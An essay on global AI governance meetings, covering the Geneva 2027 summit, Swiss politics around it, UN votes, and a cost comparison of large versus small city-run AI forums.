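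The best counterexample to the explanation comes from the UN. In autumn 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution about AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. The text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. The resolution has more supporters than the New Delhi declaration, even though its wording is much firmer.

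The resolution's strong wording was possible because the General Assembly decides by vote. Supporters can pass a resolution without the support of a few countries, whereas a summit host wants every important participant to sign. But the strong wording did not win over the governments that would have to change their practice. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained.

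The number of signatures therefore seems to matter less than which ones the host feels it needs. In 2023 Britain got both the United States and China to sign a text that referred to catastrophic harm. By 2026 the White House rejected global governance of AI outright, and India wanted American support enough to accept a text that had lost its own theme. Paris fits this pattern less well, because France wrote almost nothing about severe risks and still did not get the American signature. The French hosts had chosen a different agenda, and there is little sign that any large group of signatories forced it on them.

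## What a "civilisation leap forum" in one city could add or duplicate

Nobody appears to have held or announced an event called a "civilisation leap forum", in English or Chinese, so it remains a proposal without a host, date or budget. It would also join many existing AI events.

### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

| Date | Meeting | Place | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second UN Dialogue | New York | "Common understandings" among governments |
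| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Geneva | A joint declaration |
| Back to back with the summit | AI for Good Global Summit | Geneva | Demonstrations of practical uses of AI |
| July 2027, if it keeps its usual month | WAIC | Shanghai | Business deals and texts on AI governance |
| From September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | New York | Possibly new terms for the UN panel and Dialogue |
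| 2028 | Sixth AI summit | United Arab Emirates | On the Swiss plan, a further version of the Geneva declaration |

The week of the Geneva summit will be busy even without a new forum. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the organisers scheduled the summit next to AI for Good, the annual event of the UN's telecommunications agency. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists a third event, PAIRS, a symposium on participatory AI research.

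The theme of the Swiss summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss communications office's page on the event, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Neither refers to extreme risks or long-term social change, but the office says the framework is open enough to accommodate new developments.

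The main event in Geneva should cost about 6 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is cheap for an AI summit. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from UVEK and EDA, the two ministries preparing the event, puts Britain's spending on Bletchley Park at about 43 million francs. For Paris, one paper gives €13 million without security, and a later one gives about 11 million francs.

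Much of the saving comes from inviting ministers instead of heads of government, whose security and protocol would have cost several million francs more. Geneva also has conference halls and diplomatic missions that can handle ministers without special arrangements. The ministries accepted that a summit without leaders would probably attract less attention, but the ministers in Seoul showed that it need not produce a weaker text.

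Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the Geneva summit, wants it to produce a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later (Blick, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will be the host by then (Swissinfo, 2026), so the plan depends on the Emirates wanting to continue a Swiss text. The previous, current and next hosts consult one another informally, but nothing obliges a host to take up its predecessor's work, and India dropped much of the language that France had put into the Paris statement.

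### What Swiss members of parliament asked for

On 2 October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, called for a more ambitious 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that they wanted the discussions to centre on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding statements of intent. They also asked for more resources and an explicit target, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, presented the demand as growing pressure on a minister who preferred weak regulation.

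The government does not appear to have answered them by late November. It did answer what seems to be a separate motion, in which the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories asked Switzerland to use the summit to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement on severe AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the government had rejected the motion, although it partly shared the concern. The motion would still bind the government if both chambers of parliament approved it, but little time remains before June.

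A forum can reject a treaty process and still produce verifiable results. The Geneva declaration could, for example, set a date by which each signatory appoints an office to receive warnings about AI incidents. Anyone could then check which governments had done so.

Rösti's position makes a demanding text less likely. He told Blick that he did not want to stifle innovation and that Switzerland's direct democracy could cushion risks without overregulation. He also wants companies to set many of the standards for trustworthy AI. Direct democracy is a reasonable safeguard against a bad Swiss law, but most of the extreme risks would come from American or Chinese companies, and Swiss voters have no say over how those companies train their models.

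### What a city could add, function by function

A city can't sign an agreement for its country, and it usually doesn't decide who gets a visa to attend its event. City powers vary by country, but many cities buy software, run schools and buses, and keep detailed records on their services. Those powers are a better starting point for a new forum than a summit's agenda.

| Function | Who does it now | What a city could add |
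|---|---|---|
| Agreement between states | AI summits, the UN, the G7, US–China talks | A place for unofficial talks |
| Scientific assessment | International AI Safety Report, UN Scientific Panel | Figures on local jobs and services |
| Company promises | Seoul and New Delhi commitments, White House accord | Contract terms for what it buys |
| Model testing | Government institutes and developers | Tests of the products its staff use |
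| Help for poorer countries | UN agencies, WAICO, the New Delhi platforms | Exchanges of staff, contracts and software |
| Exchange between cities | Mayors AI Forum, GovAI Coalition | Little, unless the existing groups leave a gap |
| Public deliberation | Mostly consultations before summits and UN meetings | A residents' assembly with a promised reply |
| Long-range questions | Universities and academic forums | A link to decisions that someone must take |

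A city that tried to produce another agreement between states would duplicate the most existing work and add the least. It could still try to influence such an agreement. Switzerland plans preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" in the months before the Geneva summit, and organisers can announce their own on the summit's website. A listing would be an easy way to find an audience, but the diplomats drafting the declaration would not have to use the event's results.

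A meeting in Zurich had a more direct route to government. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) describes an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026, which two Swiss ambassadors, Thomas Schneider and Markus Reubi, helped moderate. The organisers, an AI conference and a foundation, prepared their findings for a government meeting in Bern twelve days later. ICT4Peace (2026) had asked participants to focus on what Geneva should deliver and what governments could implement and measure. The priorities the government published in August were still broad, so the roundtable's influence is hard to see, but the organisers at least knew who would receive their advice and when.

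The forum could also hold unofficial talks between rival countries, provided the host is patient. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for about five years before the official meeting it helped to prepare.

A third global scientific assessment would mostly cite the two that already exist, but a city could contribute figures that the international panels lack. Where the law allows, it could compare vacancies, pay and benefit claims by occupation to see whether junior office jobs were disappearing faster than others. The American and Danish evidence on this conflicts, so comparable figures from 20 cities would be useful to economists. One city's figures would be much less useful, because a large employer might have moved for reasons unrelated to AI.

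A summit can only ask a company to report serious incidents, but a city can require it in a contract and withhold payment if the supplier doesn't comply. The contract might also require the supplier to announce when it replaces the underlying model, since a new model can behave differently in a service that staff have already checked.

This works only for products that the city buys, and a supplier would find the clause harder to refuse if many cities used it. San José in California started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 largely for this purpose, and American local governments use it to share template policies and supplier agreements. The Mayors AI Forum could do the same internationally. A city interested mainly in contracts should therefore join one of these groups before founding another.

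A city can test ordinary AI products in the situations where its staff use them. If a housing office buys a chatbot, for example, its staff could ask it the same 200 questions about evictions in every language that local tenants speak, then have housing lawyers mark the answers. The network of government institutes found that literal translation can spoil a test, so a city with many native speakers of those languages is a good place for this work. A city cannot test frontier models for biological or cyber dangers, because it lacks access to unreleased models and the secret knowledge that such tests require.

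The number of forums is already a difficulty for poorer countries. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider listed the UN's Internet Governance Forum, AI for Good, UNESCO's forum on AI ethics, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, among others. He promised that Switzerland and two partner organisations would make them easier to navigate, "in particular for less resourced communities". If governments need a guide to the existing forums, another general forum will probably take more of their time than it is worth.

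Switzerland already intends to make developing countries' participation one of its themes for 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève aura lieu les 21 et*. A city could do something smaller and more practical, such as lend two software engineers to a partner city's hospitals for six months. It could also share the contracts and test questions it had used at home. Copying them costs almost nothing, but the partner would have to adapt them to its own law and languages.

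A city could probably add the most through public deliberation. The UN Dialogue took written submissions, but writing one takes time and some knowledge of the process, which favours organised groups. A city could draw 100 residents by lot, adjusting the draw to match the population in age, income and education. It would pay them for their time and let them question experts who disagree with each other. The residents would then write recommendations and vote on them. The city council would promise in advance to answer each recommendation by a fixed date.

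A council can make that promise because it controls its own schools and services. A summit of 90 governments could hardly do so. But the organisers influence the result by choosing the experts and questions, and 100 people from one city can't speak for humanity, even if the draw is fair.

Long-range questions best fit the proposed forum's name, and universities already discuss them. Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025) describes an April 2025 session in Shanghai on superintelligent machines and the human future. Zou's *Rules sought for AI-human coexistence* (2025) reports that speakers at the Beijing Forum that November wanted rules for how humans and AI live together. Peking University's *Beijing Forum 2025* (2025) describes a two-day panel on "Digital-Intelligent Civilization", where the philosophers' topics included whether language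 models can know facts.

These are serious discussions, but no official has to decide anything afterwards. The summits' declarations come from officials with real powers, but leave out how people would earn a living if machines did most of the work. A city could take a part of that question that affects its own budget or schools and put it to the people responsible for them.

### Does another forum help or get in the way?

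Researchers debated overlapping institutions long before the AI summits began. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied that debate to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which drew lessons from trade, environmental and security agreements. They concluded that a single strong body could be better than many scattered ones if governments designed it well, but might be worse if they designed it badly.

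The argument for fewer forums is partly that poor countries lack the money and staff to prepare for them all, so adding more can reduce their influence. A rich country can send a different team to each meeting, but a small foreign ministry may have one official for all digital policy. In 2027 that person would have to prepare for meetings in New York in May, Geneva in June and Shanghai in July, and could easily end up reading out prepared statements instead of negotiating.

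Overlap also allows forum-shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give it the answer it wants. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries pushed for stronger patent rules in trade negotiations because developing countries were resisting them at the UN's intellectual-property agency. In the trade talks, the rich countries could offer access to their markets in return. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argued that fragmentation generally benefits powerful states because they have the resources to switch venues, while weaker states find it harder to build lasting coalitions when the talks keep moving.

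The US government's preference for direct talks with China over UN meetings on AI fits this pattern. Companies could use a city forum similarly, by making an easy promise that the mayor would welcome shortly before a regulator asked for a harder one.

There are also good arguments against large central bodies. They are slow. The world trade negotiations that began in 1986 involved over 120 governments and took more than seven years, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time. A central body is also hard to replace if its founders misunderstand the problem or one member comes to dominate it. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor similarly argued that a loose set of climate institutions could adapt more easily than a single comprehensive one, and could let groups of willing countries proceed without the others.

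Forum-shopping can help weaker countries as well. After the patent rules came into force, developing countries took their objections about the price of medicines to the World Health Organization, where health ministers were more sympathetic than trade ministers had been.

Having several forums can also keep work on a topic going when one of them drops it. When the New Delhi declaration left out risk, the UN Scientific Panel and the researchers in Singapore kept working on it. The omission would have done more damage if one summit had been responsible for everything.

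One more forum would not automatically bring these benefits. It would be useful as an experiment if somebody recorded the result and others could copy it, which few conferences arrange, and as insurance if it could do the job of a body that closed. Another city could quite easily take over the Mayors AI Forum's work on contracts if that forum closed, but no city could get 90 governments to negotiate the Geneva summit's declaration if the summit collapsed. A new forum therefore needs a specific task that another body is neglecting or might stop doing.

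Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommended watching whether scattered institutions would organise themselves. One reason to doubt that they will is that few of the AI projects in the UN's directory involve more than one UN agency, even though the agencies all belong to the same system.

Competition for prestige makes coordination harder. In their papers, UVEK and EDA complained that UN headquarters wanted to move parts of digital policy from Geneva to New York, and that countries in the Gulf and Europe were trying to attract international organisations to their own cities. Strengthening Geneva was one of the ministries' main reasons for hosting the summit. A mayor proposing a new forum would probably have similar motives, which are legitimate but a poor guide to whether the meeting is needed.

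### Two designs compared

The two designs below are illustrations, with invented sizes, dates and costs. In the large one, a city invites 3,000 people to a three-day forum in October 2027. The programme has eight themes, from health to the future of humanity, as well as an exhibition, speeches by ministers and company executives, and a closing declaration.

In the small version of the forum, ten cities send 60 people to a two-day meeting in the same month. City treasurers, employers, union officials, economists and some residents chosen by lot consider only how a city would support its people and pay for its services if a third of its paid office work disappeared within ten years. This is a planning scenario, not a forecast. Each city promises to publish what it has done by 15 October 2028.

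| Function | Large, general forum | Small forum with one question |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between states | A declaration that binds nobody and overlaps with Geneva's | None attempted |
| Scientific assessment | Talks by authors of existing reports | Budget estimates for ten cities |
| Company promises | Announcements on stage | Requests for figures on local use of AI |
| Model testing | Product demonstrations | None |
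| Help for poorer countries | Travel grants and training sessions | Places for cities from poorer countries |
| Exchange between cities | Informal conversations | The same calculation in each city |
| Public deliberation | A public exhibition and debates | Residents help write the recommendations |
| Long-range questions | Many, with an hour or two for each | One, with a year of preparation and follow-up |

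A treasurer can start on the small forum's question with simple arithmetic. Suppose a city gets 40% of its revenue from taxes on local pay, and office workers pay half of those taxes. If a third of the office payroll disappeared and nobody found other paid work, the city would lose about 7% of its revenue (0.4 × 0.5 × 1/3). Demand for housing support and retraining would also rise. Companies might make higher profits from automation, but many cities cannot tax those profits, so participants would soon see which part of the problem needed a national government.

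Most of the work would happen outside the meeting. Six months before it, a university could run the same calculation for all ten cities, for mild, moderate and severe job losses, and send the draft to participants for correction. At the meeting they would argue about the assumptions and what to do first. One city might create an emergency fund, and another might ask its national government for a share of company taxes. In October 2028 the university would publish a page on each city, including any that had done nothing.

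If travel and hotels cost 3,000 francs a person, they would come to 180,000 francs in total. Three staff for 18 months, at 150,000 francs a year each, would cost 675,000 francs, and the research might cost another 200,000. The total, 1.055 million francs, would be less than a fifth of the estimate for the Geneva summit. The large forum would probably cost more than that summit, because few cities have Geneva's resident diplomats or a UN event in the same week to share costs with. Its organisers would also be seeking sponsorship from companies and foundations that had recently paid for other AI events.

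The large forum has advantages. It could bring in people who would never be invited to a meeting of 60, and it would get far more press attention. Chance meetings matter too, though nobody can plan or count them. And if the organisers have misjudged which question is important, a broad programme is more likely to cover the right one anyway.

The small forum would ignore loss of control and biological weapons, which many researchers would consider the wrong priority. Cities could also choose easy measures that they had already planned, as governments do at summits. Asking each city to list its existing plans before the meeting, and leaving those out of the 2028 report, would partly address this. The university should not depend on the host city for all its funding, or it may hesitate to report that the host did nothing.

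A mayor might still prefer the large version, because a meeting of sixty people about municipal revenue would seem small for a "civilisation leap forum", and its most interesting result would come a year later, possibly after an election.
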